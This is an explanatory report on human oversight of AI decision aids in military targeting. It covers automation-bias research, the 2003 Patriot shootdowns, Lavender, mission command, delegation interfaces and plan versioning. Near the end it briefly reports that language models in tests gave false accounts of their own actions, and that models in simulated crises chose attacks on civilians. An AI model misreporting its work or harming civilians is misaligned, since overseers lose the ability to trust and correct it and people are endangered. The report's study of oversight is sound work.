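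The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, made a limited change in 2017 and released a new version in January 2023. The new version took account of advances in AI and created a senior oversight group. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. The new version also replaced "shall" with "will" in the clause on human judgement. Human Rights Watch noted that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, but a Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

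The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September 2026, and there seems to be no public report that the department met it.

Other documents suggest different directions for the update. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to a shift from consent towards exception. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes future systems and the reply describes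 current practice.

The Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House has passed its own defence bill, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the full Senate had not taken up the committee's version by mid-November 2026. Both bills will expire if Congress does not enact a final one by 3 January 2027. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but it would not make the phrase more precise.

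The directive may not cover decision aids, because its current version excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not list this exclusion, but it also concerned weapon systems, so the addition probably clarified the scope more than it narrowed it. A program that ranks tracks or drafts plans does not fire anything, so its owners can reasonably argue that it is not a weapon system. The argument is weaker if the software also sends firing orders directly to a launcher, because a reviewer might then count the software as part of the weapon. Tan finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action belong.

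The exclusion leaves a gap in the rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which depends on an operator having selected the target. If a decision aid reduced 300 tracks to a list of three and the operator chose from that list, the directive governs the weapon but perhaps not the software that removed the other 297. The White House memorandum does cover software that only advises, because it requires every AI technology that national security agencies adopt to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", but does not specify how much time a person must have to act or what should happen if no one does.

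## Whether human intervention works in practice

The White House memorandum gives people a right to intervene, but they may still be unable to use it. The port's watch officer can stop a wrong action only if she has time to judge it before the intervention window closes and information that distinguishes a right proposal from a wrong one. She also needs the competence to interpret that information, the authority to refuse, and the willingness to refuse when everyone around her expects her to agree.

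If each of the five conditions held in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real failures tend to coincide, because a heavy attack shortens the time for each judgement, crowds the display and makes refusing feel more dangerous. All five would then hold in more than 59 per cent of cases overall, but less often in the attacks where a mistake would do the most harm.

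Human intervention sometimes works. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, and he was right. Reflected sunlight had triggered the warning. Petrov had several minutes to decide, knew the system well and had the authority to report his own judgement. He also had information from outside the satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles.

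### Automation bias, complacency and loss of situational awareness

Suppose the port's software labels a rescue helicopter as hostile, although a camera image clearly shows its winch. An officer with automation bias looks at the image but gives the label more weight. A complacent officer never opens the image, because the labels have been right all month. An officer who has lost situational awareness opens it but can't tell which of six tracks it shows, because she stopped following them an hour ago.

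The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because a clearer camera image might correct the biased officer but would not help the complacent one, who never opens it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error that result from automation bias: acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the machine gave no alert (omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students who monitored a simulated flight. Some had an aid that was usually right, and all had accurate gauges. Students with the aid responded to about 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded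 to 97 per cent.

Reliable automation also encourages complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored engine gauges. They noticed about 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. When they had no other tasks, they noticed nearly all the failures. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that similarly found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate.

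Better software can weaken the human check on it. If a classifier is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the officer catches 80 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of cases end in an uncorrected error. If an update cuts the classifier's error rate to 2 per cent but the officer then catches only 20 per cent of the errors, 1.6 per cent of cases still do. A fivefold cut in the classifier's errors has reduced uncorrected errors by only a fifth.

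### Experiments with automated advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine what happened as automation took over more of a task. Routine performance improved and workload fell somewhat, but people performed worse when the automation failed, and their situational awareness declined. Both problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. At the port, that is the step from displaying each track's arrival time to recommending which track to shoot.

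The trade-off may be weaker in work that people know well. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it when they tested professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. An experienced watch officer may be more like those operators than like students in a laboratory, although, unlike the operators, she faces enemies who try to deceive her.

Military command also involves severe time pressure. In a 2004 review, Cummings, who studies how people supervise automation, argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgency can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation for time-critical command decisions because the aids cannot be perfectly reliable. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, describes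 an experiment on whether people rely more on automation to cope with urgency. Participants matched missiles to missions, and the researchers changed the time requirements towards the end. Relying more on a machine under pressure may be reasonable, since an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may be better than a person's ten-second judgement.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use advice on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice in 20 per cent of rounds. Those with somewhat more switched in 25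 per cent, and those with the most in 16 per cent.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, their measure counts switches to right and wrong answers alike, so it shows how much people relied on advice, not how often the advice misled them. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

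Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could reveal the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, their statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

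The cadets had received training in military decisions and AI, which may explain the difference, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. In the practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. A difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, and the design could not measure errors of omission.

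Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The 516 cadet trials roughly match the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as rejecting advice. The historical example is also doubtful. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner for the crew of USS Vincennes, but the official investigation credited the system only with accurate sensor data.

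A reviewer who often rejects good advice can still make a system worse. In the earlier port example, 95 per cent of proposals are right, and failing to act on a right one does 10 units of harm. Suppose a reviewer stops 90 per cent of wrong proposals but also 10 per cent of right ones. If a wrong launch does 300 units of harm, she prevents an average of 13.5 units per proposal (0.05 × 0.9 × 300) and causes 0.95 (0.95 × 0.1 × 10). If wrong jamming does 2 units, she prevents only 0.09 and still causes 0.95. She should therefore review launches but not routine jamming.

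### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve a launch.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide what to do, and their screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track with IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence.

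The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered weapons worldwide and not just the threat from Iraq. It thought the Tornado's IFF transponder had probably lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for one IFF mode, and some of its communications equipment had not arrived, so it depended on a radio relay through another unit and had a poor picture of the wider airspace.

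The crew had the authority to hold fire, but little information to challenge the software with. They were fully trained, but the board found that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. It had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Waiting would have been the best intervention, since the board judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, waiting could have killed the crew if the original classification had been correct.

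On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that interference between Patriot radars had probably produced a false track. After the loss of the Tornado, the launchers were on standby so that the system could not fire without human action. An officer who saw the supposed missile ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, not realising that this would cause a launch. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired at once.

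Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. In their account, it began with an error in an automated aid, and the organisation's habit of using automatic settings made it easier. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, came to a similar conclusion in 2005, finding that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

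Two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, so the label on the screen deserved less trust than the crews had learned to give it. A crew that simply refused to fire more often would avoid some of these shootdowns but let more missiles through, which can also be deadly. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery's software stopped it from engaging an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Crews needed better ways to tell friendly aircraft from missiles, such as a working link to the wider air picture.

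### Twenty seconds per target

The most widely repeated claim about hurried approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army used during the war in Gaza. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was male, and called himself a "stamp of approval". According to the report, the army had approved this use of Lavender after a check of several hundred people found it about 90 per cent accurate.

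If those claims are right, about 10% of the people on the list did not belong there. Checking that a target is male would remove a woman from the list but would not reveal a man whom the software had confused with someone else. An officer could have had full authority to refuse but lacked the time and information to know when he should.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply concerns the rules, while the officer described his own practice, so both statements could be true. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post article from December 2024, think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the controversial use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders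 accepted.

The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer. One account is enough to justify an investigation but not to show how typical the figure was. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and which files they opened would be much better evidence. If commanders did lower the confidence threshold, careful review would have mattered even more, because more wrong names would have been on the list.

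### Whether approval proves control

Military officials often answer worries about automation by arguing that a person is in control because that person must approve every strike and may refuse. The argument has some force, since an approval step prevents the system from acting when nobody is there and identifies someone who must answer for the result.

Human approval lowers the share of wrong proposals only if reviewers approve wrong proposals less often than right ones. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, and a reviewer approves 99 per cent of the right ones and 98 per cent of the wrong ones. About 4.95 per cent of the approved proposals are then wrong, almost the same share as before her review. If she approved only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, with the same button and the same legal right to refuse, the share would fall to about 1.1 per cent.

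Responsibility can make people check more carefully. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made fewer automation-related errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, an aid's design can weaken that sense of responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that decision support systems are particularly prone to such ethical problems, and that designers of military interfaces should consider them.

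Critics of the approval argument testified in Congress on 16 September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) names the five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. The right to refuse does not answer this objection, which concerns time and information.

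Two of the witnesses' organisations also campaign for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. The calculation above supports the witnesses' argument regardless of that campaigning, but testimony cannot establish how often military reviewers approve wrong proposals. Measuring that would require data from operations or realistic trials.

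Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the point of decision or earlier, through the system's design. This is a more demanding standard than approval. American diplomats rejected the term "human control" in international talks in March 2026 and proposed the looser "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Even this wording requires more than an approval step, because someone who approves without looking has not exercised judgement or care.

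### Redesigning oversight

An article in War on the Rocks accepts that existing review cannot keep up with AI-supported targeting, but argues that armed forces should redesign oversight instead of abandoning it. It starts from a reported thousand strikes in 24 hours during the American war with Iran, a pace that leaves about 86 seconds for each decision.

That figure is based on reviewers handling the strikes one at a time. If each strike needed 30 minutes of checking, a thousand strikes would take 500 hours of work, which about 21 people on duty at all times could do in a day. The time available for each strike therefore depends partly on staffing. More reviewers would not help if a single commander had to approve every strike, or if the target was about to move.

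The article proposes that governments decide now which judgements must stay with people. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still wreck secret ceasefire talks, and no formula can determine whether killing a commander is worth losing the talks. AI would support these judgements by finding precedents and warning of allies' concerns. It could also act as a "live red team", a program that looks for legal, ethical and strategic faults in each recommendation.

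At the port, such a program could search only for evidence that a supposedly hostile aircraft is harmless, such as a delayed flight or a distress call, giving the officer information she has no time to collect herself. But its agreement with the classifier would mean little if both relied on the same faulty radar track. The article acknowledges that AI can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saved.

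Annett and Giordano propose adding compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, auditable records of each decision, and levels of autonomy that change with the risk. These measures are plausible, but Annett and Giordano report no test results, and neither does the War on the Rocks article. A useful trial would measure how often crews approved wrong proposals and rejected correct ones, with and without the new safeguards.

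### How well the remedies work

Showing people a machine's reasons can increase their trust in its wrong answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

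One such design asks people to decide before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. The West Point cadets also answered before they received advice, so officers who see the machine's recommendation first may follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did.

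There is stronger evidence for displaying uncertainty. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots an aid for dealing with ice on a simulated aircraft, and showed some of them its changing level of confidence. These pilots had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a decision when the aid's advice was wrong. However, the benefit depends on the confidence figure being informative. When a classifier is confidently wrong, displaying its confidence would mislead the officer further.

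A force can test whether reviewers are still checking by having supervisors insert proposals they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The test shows how often reviewers miss errors, which an approval rate alone does not. Planted cases also make errors less rare. This helps because people are poor at finding things they rarely see. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), observers missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent of those that appeared in 1 per cent of images.

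A small number of planted errors gives only a rough measure of how often a crew detects them. If a crew catches 24 of 30, its true detection rate could plausibly lie between 63 and 91 per cent. Planted errors could also be dangerous in a live weapon system, because someone might fire at a false track or dismiss a real one as a test. The port should use them in exercises or in planning software that cannot send orders.

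Seeing an aid fail during training also helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the aid did not flag). Teaching officers to question a hostile label may therefore do little to make them search for an aircraft that the software has not flagged.

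CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for users, because misunderstanding what a system can do contributes significantly to accidents. After comparing Airbus and Boeing cockpits, it also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Even well-trained officers therefore need a display that makes wrong labels easy to notice.

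The 1993 experiment supports limits on workload, since people noticed nearly all failures when monitoring was their only task. A force could set the maximum number of proposals per reviewer based on how long a proper check takes. If a check takes five minutes, one person can do at most 12 an hour. The force would also need a rule for proposals above the limit, because letting them go ahead unreviewed would reduce the reviewer's workload without protecting the people affected by the proposals.

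A second reviewer helps less than he or she would if the two reviewers' errors were independent. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in the same flight simulation, the crews made as many errors of omission and commission as individuals did. If two people each missed 20 per cent of errors independently, both would miss only 4 per cent. But two officers at one screen see the same label and may each assume that the other has checked it. A second reviewer who works separately from different evidence should do better, but that arrangement needs to be tested.

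Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July 2026, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. The bill's other main requirement, that intentionally lethal uses be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", is less demanding because a bare approval step might satisfy it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the bill would also require commanders and operators to retain appropriate levels of human judgement.

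A source that does not use AI can still be wrong or out of date. Common Dreams reports that Pentagon investigators found outdated imagery, flawed intelligence and excessive reliance on the Maven system in the American air campaign against Iran. An officer who checked a target against an old satellite photograph would follow the verification rule but could still approve a strike on a building whose use had changed. The rule would be stronger if it also required the source to be recent and independent of the data behind the machine's recommendation.

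## Keeping a shared concept of operations

People and machines need to work from one current plan, because even a careful check of a machine's proposal fails if the officer uses a plan that the commander has since changed. The plan's core is the concept of operations (CONOPS), a statement of how a force intends to accomplish its mission, including who does what and within what limits. Several related terms describe things that a force can share without sharing a plan.

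| Term | What it covers | Example at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | How the force will accomplish its mission | The jamming crew turns unidentified aircraft back, and the patrol boat identifies any that keep coming |
| Commander's intent | The purpose and the result she wants | The fuel terminal and the ships are still intact in the morning |
| Common operating picture | A shared display of the situation | Six unidentified tracks and the positions of the port's own units |
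| Rules of engagement | When and how troops may use force | No fire over the town without her permission |
| Shared mental model | Similar expectations in people's minds about events and one another | The jamming crew expects the boat to stay back until the jamming stops |

### One picture, two plans

Suppose the patrol boat's captain and the jamming crew see the same drone on their screens. The captain thinks the plan is to follow it back to whoever launched it, while the crew thinks the plan is to drive it off. He closes in, and the crew jams both the drone and his radio. Every symbol on both screens is correct, but neither screen shows what the other unit is trying to do.

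A shared display does not ensure that everyone has noticed the same events. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes a US Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the common operating picture. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called the staff member to make sure. Software could now record who has opened an alert, but that is weak evidence that they understood it.

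Klein, Woods and colleagues set four conditions for joint activity. The participants must agree to work together, which includes repairing misunderstandings and warning the others before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to redirect one another when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) emphasises that people must be able to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it.

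Designers can give a machine the duties that follow from a promise, even though it cannot make one. For example, a drone can signal that it is low on fuel and about to leave its post. Predictability is harder to design, because a system that adapts to its operator also becomes harder for the operator to anticipate. A force may therefore prefer a drone that always searches in the same pattern to one that searches slightly better but less predictably.

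### Mission command

Under mission command, the commander states the intent and subordinates choose the means. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the idea to the Prussian army of the 19th century, when greater distances and speeds made it impossible to direct a whole battle from one place. NATO defines it as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The article objects that many writers replace "intent" with "planning" or "control". Subordinates would then only carry out a finished plan, as under the centralised "detailed command" that the article attributes to Russia.

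Boyd described mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave him wide freedom in how to achieve it. At the port, the commander might tell the patrol boat's captain to keep unidentified aircraft away from the fuel terminal until dawn. The captain could then choose his own position, and if the jammer failed he could move without asking, because he would know the jammer's purpose.

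*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) applies the same idea to machines. Delegation defines a space within which the subordinate may act without blame. Blaming a machine achieves nothing, but the limits of that space still help to locate a fault. If a drone exceeded its limits, its designers have to explain why. If it did harm within them, the commander has to reconsider the limits.

### Instructions a machine can act on

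A machine under mission command needs goals, priorities, limits, and conditions for asking or stopping. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five kinds of instruction, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. The examples here concern an uncrewed truck taking fuel to the radar station behind the hills.

| Instruction | The machine's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | Deliver the fuel by 05:30 |
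| A full or partial plan | Follow it, or report that it cannot | Take the coast road and then the hill track |
| Something to avoid | Avoid it, or report that it cannot | Do not cross the hill bridge with a full load |
| Something to include | Do it, or report that it cannot | Stop at the checkpoint |
| Priorities | Choose whatever scores best by them | A late delivery is better than a lost truck |

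Unlike the first four instructions, priorities do not tell the machine when to report a problem. A machine with only priorities can always find a highest-scoring action, even if every available action is terrible. The commander should therefore add conditions like the triggers that call for human attention. For example, the truck could ask for instructions if its best route carried more than a 10 per cent risk of loss, and stop if it could no longer determine its position.

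These instructions still leave much unstated. Miller's 2014 paper gives the example of a captain calling a "Hail Mary", a long pass in American football. The captain does not have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, because they share the rules and conventions of their society. Miller calls this background of unstated rules and priorities a "backplane". A human driver taking fuel to the radar station would not force an ambulance off the road to save a minute, but a route planner might if nobody had forbidden it. Language models have since learned many such conventions from text, but they do not reliably follow them. The models in Drinkall's simulated crises chose attacks on civilian objects.

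Priorities also have to fit those of higher headquarters. Miller describes a system that allocates radio capacity by the value commanders assign to each kind of message. Each level can let its superior's value prevail, treat it as an upper or lower limit, or average the two. In one example, a unit commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5, which prevails. The top commander values it at 0.7, and averaging this with 0.5 gives 0.6. Before relying on the message getting through, the unit needs to know that a request it considered almost vital now has a middling value.

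### Calling a play

Giving all these instructions separately would take too long in a fight. Miller's company developed an interface called Playbook, named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. By calling a play by name, a person gives the software a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. This works only if the person and the software break tasks down the same way, so Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that both need the same hierarchical model of the task.

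One prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. An operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The software already defined such a mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, with take-off as the first step of flying in. It could therefore complete a plan for several aircraft after as few as five selections. An operator with more time, or less trust in the software, could go further down this hierarchy of tasks and specify details such as the formation. The software also had to report instructions it could not carry out, for example if a target was too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

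The evidence for this approach is encouraging but thin. Miller's early paper describes proofs of concept without rigorous tests on users. Parasuraman and colleagues, including Miller, then tested a simple version in RoboFlag, a simulated game in which one person directs several robots to capture an opponent's flag. They reported in 2005 that flexible delegation improved performance. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) concludes that this work "partially validated" the concept. It calls for tests in realistic military scenarios and warns that such interfaces could increase workload or slow switching between tasks. Parasuraman also co-wrote that paper, so this cautious assessment comes from people who developed the idea.

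A game with fixed rules is also a favourable test, because its designers can foresee most of the plays. In war, an operator will sometimes need a play that the playbook lacks. The interface must then let her build a new plan from smaller tasks, but Miller's prototype did not yet let users define new top-level plays.

### Keeping the plan current

To share a plan with machines, a staff has to write it in a form the machines can process. Researchers developed battle management languages for this purpose, which are restricted languages in which an order or report specifies who does what, when, where and why. C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published in 2020, builds on this work. Command systems, simulations and robotic vehicles can use it to exchange orders and reports, so a staff can try an order in a simulation before sending it to the vehicles.

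A standard format reduces ambiguity, but it does not ensure that a vehicle can use everything in the order. For example, an order may give "protect the hospital" as the purpose of a task, but this will not affect what the vehicle does unless its software takes that purpose into account when ranking threats.

The staff then has to confirm that everyone has understood the plan. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this grounding. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, describe four steps taken from Clark's work: the recipient has to notice a message, take in its contents, understand it and act on it. Someone who acts correctly on a message has probably read it, but receiving a message does not guarantee understanding it, so an automatic acknowledgement from a vehicle's computer establishes only that the message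 arrived.

Armed forces often ask the recipient of an order to repeat it. Klein and colleagues doubt that this helps much in general, because people tend to go into detail only when they are unsure, and then they would probably have asked anyway. They think it is better for the sender to explain the order's purpose. With machines, a small test may work better than either. After a change of priorities, the headquarters could send each vehicle two imaginary tracks to rank. A wrong ranking would show that the vehicle had not applied the change, although a correct one would cover only that case.

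Plans change, so each version needs a number, the name of whoever issued it, a time and a list of changes. Sending only the changes saves radio capacity, but a vehicle that missed version 6 cannot correctly apply the changes in version 7. Each message should therefore include the number of the version it builds on, so that the vehicle can request any versions it missed.

A new version should also include the reason for the change. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami that its dispatcher rerouted around a line of thunderstorms. The captain and the first air traffic control centre agreed, but the next centre rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controllers knew about the storms, but their knowledge was incomplete. The dispatcher, who was responsible for about 30 other aircraft, thought the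 matter was closed. The aircraft had to circle south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them to reach Miami. The controllers at the second centre needed to know why the dispatcher had changed the route. A version number alone would not have prevented the problem, because they already knew they were rejecting a change.

While the plan is under way, each unit has to report significant deviations from it. Miller's 2014 paper cites anaesthetists supervising several operations at once, who review the plans at the start, receive regular updates and may be interrupted only for a significant deviation. Fixed thresholds for such reports are hard to set, and Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that they usually trigger an alarm too early or too late. A better threshold depends on who relies on the unit. The radar station hardly needs to know that the fuel truck is ten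 minutes late if the truck will still meet its deadline, but a three-minute delay may matter to a patrol boat waiting to escort the truck through a gap in the enemy's patrols.

In tests, researchers have observed language models giving false accounts of their own actions. A staff can therefore no longer rely on Miller's 2014 statement that machines had so far never tried to mislead their supervisors about following instructions. The staff should compare an agent's reports with independent records, such as its position on radar.

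Finally, the plan has to specify what each vehicle does when it loses contact. Many drones already return to a set point when the control signal fails. That is safe for the drone, but it lets an enemy send drones away by jamming the signal. A vehicle could instead follow its last plan until the plan expires, and then only observe and record. Suppose outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes. If the plan expired 10 minutes after contact was lost, the vehicle would stop its normal work in about 61 per cent of outages (e^−0.5). If the plan expired after 30 minutes, the vehicle would do so in only 22 per cent (e^−1.5), but it might follow an outdated plan for up to half an hour.

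### The port and the hospital

Suppose version 6 of the port's plan gives the port a priority of 0.7 and a nearby hospital 0.3. At 02:10, after the last tanker has sailed and the hospital has taken in wounded sailors, the commander issues version 7, which gives the port 0.2 and the hospital 0.8. An uncrewed scout vehicle misses the change because jamming cut its link to headquarters at 02:05. It can still reach a nearby launcher crew by short-range radio, and the crew also receives recommendations from headquarters by cable.

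At 02:20 two drones appear, one heading for the port and the other for the hospital. The launcher has one interceptor ready. Both decision aids have the same tracks and estimate the threat at 0.7 for the port and 0.6 for the hospital. Each aid multiplies these estimates by its stored priorities.

| Aid | Score of the port drone | Score of the hospital drone | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout vehicle, version 6 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | Fire at the port drone |
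| Headquarters, version 7 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Fire at the hospital drone |

The crew has one interceptor, so it cannot follow both recommendations. Comparing the two displays would not explain the conflict, because the tracks match. The scout vehicle does not report a deviation, because it is following its plan exactly. If its plan expires after 30 minutes without contact, it will stop making recommendations at 02:35, 15 minutes too late.

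Headquarters could have noticed shortly after 02:10 that the scout vehicle had not acknowledged version 7. An alert officer would then have warned the launcher crew to ignore the vehicle's recommendations. But the warning depends on someone noticing a missing message during an attack and knowing who relies on that vehicle.

A version number on every recommendation is the safeguard that reliably catches the conflict. The launcher's software holds version 7, so it sets aside a recommendation based on version 6 and shows the crew the reason. It can still use the scout vehicle's tracks, because an outdated ranking does not make the observations wrong. If the launcher crew had missed the change too, the recommendation from headquarters would arrive with a higher number than the crew's plan, and the software would request the missing version before anyone fired.

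This check works only if at least one recommendation comes from someone with the new plan. If an explosion had cut the launcher crew's cable before 02:10, the crew and the scout vehicle would both hold version 6, and only the expiry time would limit the error. The enemy could also send a false version 8, so each version needs a digital signature. And if two officers could each issue a version 7, two different plans could have the same number, so only one person at a time should have the authority to issue new versions.

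### European Command's shared environment

US European Command is replacing its older common operating picture with the Decision Advantage Environment, which it built with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Cameron Stanley, who heads that office, told Congress in May 2026 that the new environment turns the Maven Smart System into a single AI-powered command and control system, and is now the "gold standard" for collaboration between staff directorates and between domains such as air and sea (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Stanley is assessing a product that the office helped build, and gives no measurements to support the assessment.

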